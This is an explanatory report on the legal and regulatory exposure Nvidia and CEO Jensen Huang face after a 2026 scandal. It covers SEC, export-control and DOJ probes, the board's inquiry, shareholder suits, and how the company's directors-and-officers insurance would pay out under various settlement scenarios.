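On December 4 Nvidia told the SEC in a late-filing notice that investors should no longer rely on management's conclusion that its financial controls were effective in January 2026, or on the report on those controls by its auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). It also withdrew the conclusions about its disclosure procedures that it had given in its annual report and two later quarterly reports. Nvidia says the weaknesses caused no error in its past accounts.

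The SEC could still bring a case, because listed companies must keep adequate controls even if their reported figures are correct. In 2023 the games company Activision Blizzard paid $35 million to settle SEC charges, partly because it had no proper procedure for passing workplace complaints to the people who wrote its disclosures. Nvidia has now described a similar gap. The outcomes of earlier hotline reports about a former executive officer, apparently Ajay Puri, did not reach the right people, and its policy did not specify when staff had to escalate such reports.

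Puri's case may also raise a harder disclosure question than Huang's. He married Cenly Chen, then an executive at Super Micro, in March, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026). SEC rules require companies to disclose some dealings in which an executive's immediate family has a material interest, and that family includes a spouse but normally not a romantic partner who lives elsewhere. Nvidia hasn't said that it should have disclosed anything about either man under those rules.

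The SEC can also pursue Huang personally. In January 2023 it charged Steve Easterbrook of McDonald's with misleading investors about his dismissal, and he accepted a $400,000 penalty and a five-year ban from running listed companies.

A fine alone would matter little to Nvidia. Rogelberg notes that the company paid the SEC $5.5 million in 2022 over its cryptocurrency disclosures. That is less than a fiftieth of what it has agreed to pay investors over much the same subject.

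### The export and spying investigations

The Commerce and Justice Departments are both investigating Megaspeed. Their joint statement on the case does not identify Nvidia or Huang as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Faces Shareholder Suit as Congress Schedules Huang Interview* (2026).

*Blanche says DOJ probes Nvidia ‘because of who they are’, not crimes* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a December Reuters report that Megaspeed's records show $13.3 billion in deals for Nvidia hardware. Commerce can fine a company up to twice the value of an unlawful transaction, and Applied Materials paid roughly that maximum. If investigators showed that Nvidia had knowingly sold $1 billion of chips for diversion to China, the maximum fine would be $2 billion. Most of the evidence so far concerns Megaspeed's conduct, and investigators would need much more about what Nvidia knew.

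Nvidia disclosed on December 4 that it is re-evaluating certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan for compliance with US rules. It did not say who shipped them or what might be wrong. This newer issue could be more awkward than the earlier ones if Nvidia itself was the exporter, because it could not simply blame a dishonest customer, and Commerce can impose civil penalties for an unlicensed export without proving intent. Companies that report their own violations early usually get lower penalties, so Nvidia has good reason to investigate thoroughly.

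The Justice Department's public statements have been much more favorable to Nvidia. Around the time of the December 3 hearing, a department official said it had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. On December 6, Attorney General Todd Blanche said the department had "absolutely not" found evidence of a crime by either, according to ABC News' *Blanche* (2026).

Blanche was less clear about whether anyone is investigating Nvidia. He told ABC that there were "investigations going into" Huang's company because of the companies it deals with. The same day, he told CBS, "It's not investigations into Nvidia" (Ma, 2026, *Trump claimed Nvidia's Jensen Huang was 'exonerated' but AG Blanche leaves open*). He also said that Nvidia was part of the Megaspeed case but not a target.

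These statements are consistent if Blanche used "target" as prosecutors do. The Justice Department's manual defines a target as someone whom substantial evidence links to a crime, and a "subject" as someone whose conduct falls within the scope of an investigation. A subject can become a target, and Blanche did not rule that out. He told CBS that his department would charge anyone at Nvidia, including the chief executive, if it learned of a crime, and that it might learn something "tomorrow or next week or next month".

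The department may also have found nothing because it had not looked closely. Three people told Reuters that it had not formally investigated Huang before clearing him, according to Raw Story's *Todd Blanche cleared Nvidia CEO without ever opening formal probe into him* (2026).

That makes the FBI investigation Hals lists hard to explain, since the FBI is part of the Justice Department. Its scope is not public, but it may concern Alice Huang and what China hoped to learn, with Jensen Huang as a witness or possible victim. Counterintelligence investigations often end without charges and remain classified, so shareholders may never see what the agents found.

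Legal experts expect Huang to avoid an indictment but thought he could lose his security clearance (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony raises questions about possible legal fallout*). Energy Secretary Chris Wright said on December 4 that the department had already revoked it, when Huang resigned, and had no plans to restore it (ABC News, 2026, *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report as it investigates*). People with clearances generally have to report close relationships with foreign nationals, and knowingly hiding one from the government can be a crime. This reporting requirement may be a more direct legal risk for Huang than the chips, because it depends on his own disclosures.

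### California's investigation

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced on November 19 that he had subpoenaed Nvidia under the state's corporate securities law. He is examining whether Nvidia misled investors and whether its actions let China improperly obtain advanced chips or confidential information (Larson 2026, *California Probing If Nvidia Misled Investors on China Risks*).

Bonta's investigation matters mainly because the White House cannot end it. He said Nvidia's conduct raised "bright red flags", but he had only just asked for the documents. He had also said his next step would depend on whether anyone could have broken California law, which would give his office jurisdiction.

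### The December 3 hearing

Three House committees arranged to interview Huang on December 1 and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, the next day. House lawmakers questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3.

According to Inquisitr, Huang said he had had affairs with Alice Huang and with a senior Nvidia employee, going much further than he had in his November email. Kistenmacher therefore no longer has to prove the relationship with Alice Huang through newspaper reports, but he still has to show when it began and which of Nvidia's public statements it made misleading.

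Huang also testified that he had not told the board about the affair. That testimony helps the directors, who can hardly have ignored something he kept from them, but it adds to the evidence that he hid the relationship from people who would have wanted to know.

On exports, Huang said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". It was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules. The plaintiffs will want to know when he came to believe that smuggling was taking place. A belief he held in December 2026 does not prove that Nvidia had evidence against Megaspeed in October 2025, when it said it had found none.

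According to Mollman and Feldman, Huang also described the effort to bring him back, saying that Trump had called twice while Huang was out of office and that Vance had offered to make officials available to the directors. His account supports press reports that Vance helped the board get its assurances.

Senators from both parties accused Huang of misleading investors and lying to the public, according to *Highlights From Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before Congress* (Wang, 2026). Such accusations are not evidence, and a judge would give them little weight unless the senators had documents to support them.

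Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter, and warned Huang that this was not "a series of hearings you must endure", according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). Senator Pete Ricketts called for subpoenas to Nvidia's directors. The committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

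The chair of the House's China committee called Huang's testimony "not credible", Stanciuc reports. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that in 2027 Huang and Teter would face more questions and Nvidia's advanced chip sales to China would face more scrutiny, according to a related story listed in EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Rise More Than 5.5% After Blanche Says DOJ Found No* (2026).

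Some of what Congress uncovers may help Nvidia. According to Larson, the Foreign Affairs Committee released confidential information in November showing that Commerce had approved sales of nearly 900,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies in 2026, as of May. Nvidia can point out that many of its chips reached China with the government's permission, though those licences would not be a defence for chips that arrived without one.

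### The board's own inquiry

The independent directors' inquiry was originally meant to examine whether anyone had compromised company secrets or national security, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Board Retains Wachtell Lipton for Jensen Huang Inquiry* (2026). Dina's *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (2026) reports that the inquiry has since widened to cover Huang's relationships with employees, Puri's relationship with a former Super Micro sales leader, and possible breaches of export rules.

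Rehiring Huang left these questions unanswered. Trump's assurance concerned national security and evidence of crimes, but Nvidia's directors also have to decide whether Huang and others broke company rules and what to do about it. The SEC and the Justice Department give companies credit for investigating themselves, and abandoning the inquiry would have forfeited that credit.

Nvidia's auditor, PwC, also needs to know whether anyone broke the law, because federal rules require an auditor that learns of a possible illegal act to assess whether it probably happened and how it affects the accounts. Nvidia plans to file the delayed quarterly report within an extension that ends on December 9. Its next annual report, due by early April 2027, will be a harder test because PwC must again give an opinion on the company's controls.

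The inquiry's published remit covers what Huang, Puri and the company did but does not mention the board. Investigators could therefore finish without establishing the facts that matter most in the derivative suits: whether the audit committee discussed Megaspeed, what it did with Senator Warren's letter, and whether directors knew about the "no sell" list.

The directors' independence is the other difficulty. *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) cites Nada Kakabadse, a governance professor at Henley Business School, who thinks directors stop being independent after about eight years. Harvey Jones has served on Nvidia's board for 33 years. Kakabadse's limit is a recommendation, and no Delaware court would disqualify a director on tenure alone. The bigger problem is still that the independent directors themselves voted to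 bring Huang back.

Nvidia could make the inquiry's findings more credible by appointing new directors to supervise Wachtell and expanding the inquiry to cover the board's conduct. The investigators would also need access to personal phones, since Huang's private messages may matter more than his company email. Employees would need a way to speak without Huang learning who said what. He had as many as 60 direct reports, according to Rogelberg, which means many of the best witnesses work directly for him.

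Even a thorough report would not end the derivative suits by itself. Delaware lets a board give a special litigation committee the power to decide whether the company should pursue a shareholder's claims. The committee must prove that it was independent, acted in good faith and investigated reasonably, and the judge may still reject its conclusion. In 2003 a Delaware judge found that two Stanford professors on such a committee at Oracle were not independent enough, because the directors they were investigating had close ties to Stanford. Nvidia has not said that its independent directors have this power.

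No law requires Nvidia to publish Wachtell's report, and the company has not promised to. Nvidia would have to disclose some findings in its SEC filings, such as a significant legal liability or an error in its accounts. Wells Fargo's board went further in 2017 by publishing a 110-page report on the bank's fake accounts scandal.

Nvidia may have difficulty keeping the report from shareholders if the government wants it. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit held that a company that voluntarily gives privileged documents to the government generally loses the right to withhold them from private plaintiffs. Nvidia may have to choose between earning credit for cooperation and protecting its lawyers' conclusions. Lawyers often try to avoid the problem by giving officials only the underlying facts.

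### From an investigation to a lawsuit

Investors can use government findings to build a case they would otherwise struggle to make. The Commerce Department fined the disk drive maker Seagate $300 million in 2023 for selling to Huawei without a licence, and investors then sued, alleging that Seagate had concealed the sales. A federal judge approved a $175 million settlement on November 17, 2026, according to EconoTimes. Nvidia's investors sued before any such finding, so they need evidence from the investigations to complete their case.

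The lead plaintiff will probably file a new complaint in the spring, which may strengthen the investors' case. It can use everything public by then, including testimony, filings and records that Congress releases. Judges have also occasionally given investors early access to documents that a company had already handed to the government.

Nvidia's December 4 filing may be the most useful new material for investors. Until then they relied mainly on remarks to reporters, such as the claim that Huang's dealings were normal. They can now cite the annual report, in which Nvidia said its controls were effective. The chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify such reports. Huang knew about his own relationships, and Nvidia has since said that senior managers' failure to report theirs was part of the weakness in its controls.

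The shares fell 7.8% on the day of the filing, so investors could also try to extend the class period to include that loss. They would have to separate the effect of the news about controls from the effects of the hearing and the delay. According to Inquisitr, DA Davidson analyst Gil Luria thought the delay most likely reflected the need to add disclosures after Huang's testimony, in which case it would not be material. Nvidia can also argue that it honestly held its opinion of its controls at the time it gave it. Kress and the finance staff could say so more convincingly than Huang could.

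The hotline failures help the derivative plaintiffs, who previously had no clear defect in Nvidia's reporting system to cite. Schnipper can now argue that complaints about a senior executive did not reach the right people because the company had no rule for passing them on. But Nvidia did have a hotline, and a mediocre reporting system does not by itself show bad faith.

Favourable findings would help the defence. If Commerce found that Megaspeed had not diverted chips, investors would have trouble proving that Nvidia's statement about diversion was false, and the directors would face little risk of having to answer for an export penalty. If Wachtell found that Huang had leaked nothing, Nvidia could argue that the November falls in the share price reflected fears that proved unfounded. A decision not to prosecute would help less, because prosecutors must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt,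 while investors need only show that their claims are more likely true than not. Huang's admission that he kept the affair from the board would still stand in all of these cases.

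## What Nvidia's D&O insurance covers and who would pay

Nvidia would probably pay investors in the class action from its own cash, because it reportedly has no insurance against that kind of claim. Its policy reportedly covers only its directors and officers, for up to $950 million, and includes debts that Delaware law bars Nvidia from paying on their behalf.

### The three parts of a standard policy

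| Part | Who receives the money | When insurers pay | Usual retention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Side A | A director or officer | The company can't or won't pay for that person | None |
| Side B | The company | The company has paid a director's or officer's costs | Yes |
| Side C | The company | Investors bring a securities claim against the company | Yes |

A retention is the part of a loss the company pays before its insurers do, much like the deductible on a car policy. According to *Red Flags Everywhere!* (2026), a guide for directors by the law firm MoFo, the retention on Sides B and C can reach several million dollars, while Side A insurers typically pay from the first dollar.

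The three parts usually share one limit, which can leave directors with too little coverage. If a company with a $500 million policy settles a securities class action for $450 million and the insurers pay all of it under Side C, only $50 million remains for directors facing a derivative suit over the same events. Many companies therefore buy a separate Side A policy that only individuals can draw on.

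### What Nvidia bought

The Insurer, a trade publication owned by Thomson Reuters, reported on November 14 that Nvidia had up to $950 million of insurance for its directors and officers but none for the company's own costs in securities suits. Claims Journal carried a Reuters article that repeated these findings.

The Financial Times reported a limit of $900 million the same weekend, citing two people familiar with the policy. The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia exposed to massive lawsuits following CEO ouster* repeats the FT's account, which names Beazley, AIG and Chubb among the insurers. The $50 million difference would matter only if claims nearly used up the cover. Nvidia did not respond to Reuters' questions, so it has confirmed neither figure.

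The Financial Times' sources said Nvidia had bought only Side A cover. Reuters did not mention Side B by name, but described insurance that pays what Nvidia cannot indemnify, which is what Side A does. Nvidia therefore probably has no Side B cover, though the evidence is the word of two unnamed people. If they are right, the insurance would not reimburse Nvidia for paying Huang's lawyers.

Few listed companies buy only Side A cover. In a 2018 survey by the insurance broker WTW, more than 80% of public companies said they bought Sides B and C as well. The survey is old, but lawyers and brokers told the Financial Times that going without Sides B and C is still uncommon.

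Nvidia seems to have had broader cover in the past. It says its insurers will fund most of the settlement in the 2018 cryptocurrency suit. The policy in force when a claim is first made normally pays, so Nvidia's 2018 policy presumably covered either the company's own liability or its cost of indemnifying Huang. Nvidia has not explained when or why it gave up that cover.

### Why a company with $50 billion in cash might skip Side C

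Nvidia has more than $50 billion in cash, so a $1 billion settlement would use about 2% of it. Rik Goyton, who leads the D&O practice at the insurance broker CAC, told Reuters that Nvidia's balance sheet is larger than those of many insurers. He thought it reasonable to conclude that Nvidia "did not see value in the options offered to it by the marketplace". Goyton was inferring Nvidia's reasons from its finances, though he had no obvious commercial reason to defend a company that did not buy insurance, because brokers earn money when companies buy it.

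The inference is sensible because insurers have to charge more than they expect to pay out, so insurance makes most sense for losses the buyer could not comfortably absorb. Insurance would also cover little of the worst outcomes. A $500 million policy would pay half of a $1 billion settlement but only a tenth of a $5 billion one.

Nvidia saved on premiums, but its current shareholders will bear the full cost of any class settlement, which in effect moves their money to people who bought at inflated prices. Without Side B, they also bear the legal costs of every director and officer whom Nvidia indemnifies. Those costs can build up over a long time, as in the cryptocurrency case, which has lasted almost eight years. Nvidia also loses bargaining power in settlement talks. Plaintiffs often settle for roughly what the insurers will pay because collecting more is slow and uncertain, but they would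 not worry about collecting from Nvidia.

The directors, however, benefit because Nvidia has no claim on the $950 million, so even a huge class settlement could not use up their protection. In a year like 2026, Nvidia's cover is better for its directors than a standard policy of the same size, but worse for its shareholders.

### What Delaware lets Nvidia pay

Under section 145 of the Delaware General Corporation Law, Nvidia may indemnify Huang in the class action only if he acted in good faith and reasonably believed that his conduct was in the company's best interests, or at least not opposed to them. A settlement does not by itself create a presumption that he failed this test, so Nvidia could pay for Huang if he settled without admitting anything.

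For a current director or officer, the decision on whether he passed the test falls to the directors who are not parties to the suit, a committee of those directors, independent lawyers writing a formal opinion, or the shareholders. Kistenmacher sued only Nvidia and Huang, so the other directors can decide about Huang in the class action. They would have to consider whether someone who reportedly misled the general counsel could reasonably have thought he was serving the company. Deciding against him would be awkward because they publicly endorsed his candor on November 23.

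In the derivative suits, the directors are defendants themselves, so independent lawyers or the shareholders would probably have to approve indemnification of any director still in office, unless new directors join the board.

Huang's return also changed the terms on which Nvidia can pay his lawyers while a case continues. Nvidia may set any conditions it likes, or none, when it pays a former officer's lawyers. A current officer must promise to repay the money if it turns out he was not entitled to it. Contracts or bylaws may give him further rights, and most public companies make such payments mandatory, according to MoFo.

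Nvidia may pay only directors' expenses in a derivative suit because the subsection of section 145 on those suits omits the judgments and settlements listed in the subsection on suits by outsiders. OpenCasebook's *DGCL Sec. 145*, a text for law students, reads this to mean that a company has no power to pay a derivative judgment for its directors. Lawyers generally read settlements the same way, since that money is also owed to the company. A director who wins is entitled to reimbursement of expenses, but one whom the court holds liable can be reimbursed only if the court finds that he or she fairly deserves it.

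The same section lets a company buy insurance against liabilities that it could not lawfully indemnify. Side A therefore matters most in derivative suits, where Nvidia may not pay the directors' debt itself. An insurer's payment brings Nvidia money from outside the company.

### Fraud, illegal profits and other people's conduct

Nobody has published the wording of Nvidia's policy, so the terms described here are standard for the market, and Nvidia's may be better. Geoffrey Fehling and Charlotte Leszinske, lawyers at Hunton Andrews Kurth, write in *Leveraging D&O Insurance for Shareholder Derivative Claims* (2026) that standalone Side A policies can have fewer exclusions and extra features.

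D&O insurers don't pay for deliberate fraud or crime, or for profits the insured person had no right to. This exclusion usually applies only after a final judgment in the suit against that person, with no appeal left, so an insurer can't avoid paying by bringing its own case to prove the fraud. Section 145 requires similar terms in any policy a company buys from a "captive", an insurer it owns. That rule doesn't govern the insurers named in the press, but it gives an idea of how such a clause reads.

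Most suits settle before any final judgment, so the exclusion seldom applies. Abrams gives the example on The D&O Diary of a derivative suit in which shareholders accuse leaders of the biotechnology company CytoDyn of inflating the share price and then selling. Side A insurers often pay for both the defence and the settlement in such a case, despite the serious allegations.

A case about the fruit company Dole is a useful precedent because Dole, like Nvidia, was based in California but incorporated in Delaware. In 2015 a Delaware judge found after a trial that Dole's chief executive, David Murdock, and another director had cheated shareholders in a buyout, and held them liable for about $148 million. The two settled before a final judgment. One insurer refused to contribute, arguing that California law bars insurance for wilful wrongdoing. In 2021 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that Delaware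 law applied and that it permits insurance for fraud. The court also ruled that the policy's fraud exclusion did not apply.

Delaware's courts have a reputation for siding with policyholders. Seaman (2026), in *D&O Liability and Coverage*, attributes this mainly to the state's wish to remain the leading home for American companies. Business Law Today's *Delaware Continues Policyholder-Friendly Momentum on Key D&O Insurance Issues* describes the courts as committed to reading exclusions narrowly. Nvidia's directors would benefit only if a Delaware court heard the dispute or another court applied Delaware law. The policy may specify another state's law or require arbitration.

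The $2 billion insider-trading claim is the largest in the November 11 suit and may be the one insurers are least likely to pay, because they commonly argue that returning an improper gain is not a loss. Fehling and Leszinske advise companies to check whether their policy defines "loss" broadly enough to cover the remedies that derivative plaintiffs seek.

The other directors should keep their cover even if Huang committed fraud. Policies normally judge each person's conduct separately, so a final judgment against him would end only his own protection. The other directors' cover is less certain if Nvidia gave its insurers false information when it last renewed the policy. A chief executive or finance chief often signs the renewal application, and insurers sometimes try to cancel a policy if the application was false. Dedicated Side A policies usually rule out cancellation, or protect anyone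 who did not know the information was false. Nobody has reported that Nvidia's insurers are trying to cancel.

The insurers could also argue that some claims concern Huang's private life. D&O policies cover what people do as directors and officers. Statements to investors about Megaspeed clearly qualify, but a personal claim by someone he had a relationship with might not.

### Notice, related claims and investigations

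D&O insurance covers claims made during the policy period, whenever the disputed events took place, provided the company reports them in time. Harvard University lost up to $15 million of cover because it reported a claim late. It told its main insurer promptly about the lawsuit over its admissions policy, but it missed the deadline for telling the insurer that provided the next layer of cover. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld that insurer's refusal to pay.

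The risk is greater with a policy as large as Nvidia's, because $950 million of cover usually comes from more than one insurer. Brokers arrange such cover in layers, and each layer pays only after the ones below it have run out. Nvidia has to notify all the insurers, and more of them have to consent to a settlement large enough to reach the upper layers.

Insurers usually treat claims about the same or related events as one claim, made on the date of the first. The class action, the two derivative suits and any later suit over Megaspeed would share the limit of the policy in force on November 9, 2026, even if some of them were filed in 2028. Nvidia may have warned its insurers about Megaspeed in 2025, when the Commerce Department asked for its records. Such a warning could move the claims to that year's policy, whose limit nobody has reported.

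A suit over the decision to rehire Huang might count as a separate claim, since the board made that decision two weeks after the first suit. If the second suit came after the policy was renewed, the directors could argue that they had a second coverage limit. The insurers would answer that the rehiring grew out of the same scandal.

According to MoFo, modern policies typically cover directors' and officers' legal costs in an SEC investigation, but most do not pay a company's costs in an informal inquiry. Fehling and Leszinske say companies can sometimes negotiate cover for early inquiries, shareholders' requests for records and committee investigations. With only Side A cover, Nvidia probably has to pay Wachtell itself. It can also pay the lawyers who accompany its executives to interviews with Congress or the SEC, so the insurers would be involved only if it refused.

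Insurers commonly exclude fines and penalties, and the SEC usually requires people who settle with it to promise not to recover a penalty from their company or its insurers. An export penalty against Nvidia would be the company's own debt, which Side A does not cover. But if shareholders then sued the directors to make them repay Nvidia, the insurance could cover a settlement.

An exclusion for suits between insured parties could matter if Nvidia replaced its board. Insurers introduced it to stop companies from suing their own directors to collect insurance money. Policies usually make an exception for derivative suits, because Side A would be of little use without one. MoFo warns that the exclusion may still bar cover when a special litigation committee sues fellow directors, and the same could happen if new Nvidia directors had the company sue the old ones. A new board might therefore recover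 more by letting shareholders continue their derivative suits.

### A $1 billion class settlement

Suppose Nvidia and Huang settle the class action for $1 billion after spending $40 million on lawyers, and the other directors decide that Huang qualifies for indemnification. Nvidia pays the full $1.04 billion. The Side A insurers pay nothing, because Nvidia has covered all of Huang's costs. The next table compares this with what would happen under a hypothetical standard policy with a $500 million limit and a $25 million retention.

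| | Nvidia's reported cover | Imaginary standard policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insurers pay | $0 | $500 million |
| Nvidia pays | $1.04 billion | $540 million |
| Huang pays | $0 | $0 |

The outcome could change if investors insisted that Huang contribute $50 million and the directors refused to indemnify him because he had misled the company. He could then ask the Side A insurers for the money. They would probably have to pay if they had consented to the settlement, since a settlement contains no final finding of fraud. Some policies would let them try to recover the payment from Nvidia afterwards if the company could lawfully have indemnified him.

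A jury verdict that Huang had knowingly deceived investors would be far worse for him. Nvidia could hardly conclude that he had acted in good faith, and once his appeals ran out, the fraud exclusion would end his insurance coverage, leaving him to pay the damages himself. Joel Fleming, the shareholders' lawyer, called Huang's exposure "theoretically much larger than $950 million", but it would still be easier to collect from Nvidia, which can pay at once and may be liable for the same fraud.

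Plaintiffs occasionally insist that directors pay personally. In the class action over WorldCom's $11 billion accounting fraud, a New York pension fund made a group of former outside directors pay about $25 million of their own money in 2005. WorldCom had gone bankrupt, so its investors had more reason to seek money from directors than Nvidia's would. But Huang is far richer than those directors, with Nvidia shares probably worth more than $100 billion, and a pension fund that took over as lead plaintiff might want him to pay something on principle.

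### A $300 million derivative settlement

Suppose the directors settle the derivative suits for $300 million without admitting wrongdoing. Nvidia is not allowed to pay on their behalf, so the Side A insurers pay Nvidia the $300 million. The judge awards $60 million of this to the shareholders' lawyers, which leaves Nvidia with $240 million. Without Side B cover, Nvidia cannot recover the $25 million it spent defending the directors, so its net gain is $215 million. The directors pay nothing, and $650 million of cover remains for other claims.

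Boeing's directors settled in much this way, with insurers paying the full sum. Insurers have funded many settlements of oversight claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026). The leaders of Blue Bell, an ice cream company, had no such insurance, and their case went to trial in February 2026, the first of its kind to do so in the Delaware Court of Chancery. Nvidia's directors have plenty of coverage, so they are much more likely to settle if a judge lets the suits proceed.

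A derivative settlement could also recover part of what Nvidia pays in a class settlement. If Nvidia had already paid $1 billion to the class, shareholders could claim that sum from the directors as a loss to the company. A $300 million derivative settlement would then return 30% of the class payment to Nvidia before legal fees. Schnipper is attempting something similar with a contribution claim. The directors' insurance could in this way partly make up for Nvidia's lack of Side C cover, but only if the shareholders had a strong enough case that the directors had acted in bad faith.

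### A finding of bad faith

In the third case, a court finds that one director deliberately ignored a serious warning about Megaspeed and orders the director to pay Nvidia $100 million. The director must also repay the $5 million Nvidia has advanced for the director's lawyers, unless the court allows otherwise.

Whether the insurers must pay depends on exactly what the court found. A director who consciously neglects a duty acts in bad faith but does not necessarily commit fraud, break a law or make a profit. If the policy excludes only those things, the insurers owe the $100 million, and probably the $5 million too. MoFo describes filling this gap as one purpose of Side A cover. If the policy also excludes a "wilful violation of law", an insurer might still argue that ignoring a known duty was one.

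If the court also found that the director had knowingly helped customers evade export controls, the standard exclusion would apply once the appeals were over. The director would owe $105 million with no help from Nvidia or the insurers, who might also demand back any defence costs they had paid. Few people could pay that much, so Nvidia might recover only part of it. The director would have a strong reason to settle after losing the trial but before the judgment became final, as Murdock did. Nvidia might well agree, because the insurers would not have to cover a final judgment.

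### Several people drawing on $950 million

Huang, Kress and the current and former directors whom shareholders have sued might all need the insurance at once. If Huang agreed to pay Nvidia $600 million, the other directors $300 million between them, and two officers $150 million, the settlements would total $1.05 billion. If the insurers had already paid $50 million in legal costs for people whom Nvidia refused to support, the total would be $1.1 billion, which is $150 million more than the cover.

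Insurers generally pay claims as they fall due, so the result depends on who settles first.

| | If Huang settles first and the officers last | If Huang settles last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal costs already paid | $50 million | $50 million |
| Huang | $600 million | $450 million |
| Other directors | $300 million | $300 million |
| Two officers | $0 | $150 million |
| Who is short | The officers, by $150 million | Huang, by $150 million |

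Huang could cover a $150 million shortfall by selling a tiny fraction of his shares, while the same sum could bankrupt the two officers. The other directors and the officers therefore have good reason to settle before he does, or to press him to pay the shortfall himself, but they may hesitate to do either while he runs the company.

Some policies settle such conflicts in advance. A "priority of payments" clause usually puts individuals ahead of the company, which would not help here because Nvidia has no claim on this money. Some companies buy an extra layer of coverage reserved for their independent directors, but no report mentions one at Nvidia. If the insurers expected the claims to exceed the limit, they could pay the remaining money into court and let a judge divide it.

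## What insurers ask about founder control and financial ties between AI companies

On November 24, the day after Nvidia announced Huang's return, Ryan Canning of the insurer Westfield Specialty told a trade publication that brokers need to look closely at how companies oversee their founders and at the financial ties between AI companies (Snape, 2026, *Nvidia turmoil sharpens D&O scrutiny, spotlights founder-led company risks*). Brokers arrange directors and officers (D&O) insurance for companies, while underwriters at the insurers decide whether to offer it and at what price. Nvidia has an unusually powerful founder and lends to its customers on an unusually large scale.

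An underwriter has to estimate how likely a claim is and how much it would cost. Suppose an insurer provides $50 million of cover and expects to pay out the full amount once every 25 years. It needs $2 million a year to break even, before expenses. If poor oversight of the founder raised the expected frequency to once every 20 years, the insurer would need $2.5 million a year, or 25% more. Underwriters can't measure that difference so precisely, so much of their job is asking about the people who run the company.

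### Control without the votes

Huang owns less than 4% of Nvidia, and each share carries one vote. Shareholders could replace the whole board at an annual meeting, and the directors could dismiss Huang at any time. His power comes from how he has organised the company and how much investors value him.

SpaceX gave its founder, Elon Musk, much more formal protection when it listed its shares in June 2026. According to The D&O Diary, it has more than one class of shares, which limits other investors' ability to challenge management. It moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas and adopted a rule that only shareholders with at least 3% of the stock, a stake worth tens of billions of dollars, can bring a derivative suit. It also requires shareholders to arbitrate many disputes and give up class actions.

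If the courts uphold those rules, SpaceX's insurers may pay fewer claims than Nvidia's, although Musk has more formal power than Huang. At Nvidia, anyone who owns a single share can try to bring a derivative suit. A founder with voting control may be harder to restrain but also harder to sue, so an underwriter can't simply charge more for every powerful founder.

### What an underwriter would notice at Nvidia

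Huang had up to 60 direct reports, and some experts told Rogelberg that this made his authority difficult to check. No deputy sees the whole business, and a manager who notices something odd about the chief executive may not know that a colleague has noticed something similar. Huang has defended the arrangement as a way of getting information quickly without management layers, and it may well work. In court, though, a chief executive who deals directly with 60 managers will have trouble convincing a judge that he did not know what was going on, and investors often find knowledge the hardest thing to prove.

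Rogelberg also reports that Nvidia's board had no clear succession plan. When Huang resigned, the company could name only an interim replacement. A board doesn't breach its duties just by lacking a successor, but insurers care because the share price is likely to fall further when an irreplaceable founder leaves, and investors' claims grow with their losses. With a credible successor in place, Nvidia's shares would probably have fallen less when Huang resigned and risen less when he returned.

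The lack of a successor may worry Nvidia's insurers less, because they reportedly cover only individuals and would not pay the company's share of a class settlement. An insurer that had sold Nvidia a standard policy would be much more exposed to a sudden fall in the share price.

As part of the reinstatement, Nvidia promised to hire its first chief compliance officer. Delaware law does not require one, and at some companies the general counsel does the job. But somebody has to make sure that complaints about senior people reach the directors, and the hotline failures suggest that Nvidia did not always manage this. The gap could also lead to a larger penalty because, under their guidance, federal prosecutors consider whether a company's compliance staff have enough authority and direct access to the board. That matters to D&O insurers because shareholders may sue the directors to recover the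 penalty.

Of these facts, the compliance gap probably matters most to an insurer, because it matches a failure Nvidia has described in a regulatory filing. Hiring someone will not be enough to close the gap. The new officer will report to a board committee, but an underwriter would also want to know whether the officer can question Huang and obtain his messages.

Underwriters also ask about old complaints. Kahl recounts a New York Times report about Michael Winston, who joined Nvidia in September 2004 as senior vice-president of human resources. Winston said the company dismissed him two months later because he had objected to Huang's treatment of employees, and Nvidia reached a confidential settlement with him. An insurer would give one man's account of events 22 years ago little weight by itself, but it would be a reason to ask whether anyone else had left a human resources, legal or compliance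 post after a disagreement with Huang.

Insurers are also likely to ask how long the directors have served. Harvey Jones joined the board in 1993 and Brooke Seawell in 1997. Long service alone does not prove to a court that directors are too close to the founder, but it can add to the cost of a claim. People who joined when Nvidia was small may have built up enormous shareholdings, so even routine sales can be large enough to attract an insider-trading allegation like the one in the November 11 suit. But directors with that much money in the company also have a strong reason to look after it, and they know the business well.

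Underwriters may now also ask about politics. According to The D&O Diary, a shareholder sued Intel's chief executive and directors in March 2026 for giving the US government stock worth billions of dollars in response to what the complaint called extortionate threats. Trump wanted something different from Nvidia's board, but in both cases a plaintiff could ask whether the directors had decided independently. A founder with friends in the White House may be valuable to a company that needs export licences, but those friendships may also make it harder for the board to dismiss him.

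### How a supplier can help pay for its own sales

In a hypothetical deal, a young cloud company wants $3 billion of Nvidia chips but has little cash and a poor credit rating. Nvidia buys $500 million of its shares and promises to rent any computing capacity the company can't rent to others. Because of that promise, banks lend the company the other $2.5 billion. The company spends all $3 billion on chips, and Nvidia records the sale as revenue. The company then rents the chips to an AI developer in which Nvidia may also own shares.

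If the developer pays its rent, the cloud company repays the banks and orders more chips, and Nvidia's shares in the cloud company gain value. If the developer runs out of money, Nvidia could lose much of its $500 million, have to pay for computing it does not need, and miss out on the next order. Critics call this circular financing because part of the money a supplier puts into its customers comes back to it as sales.

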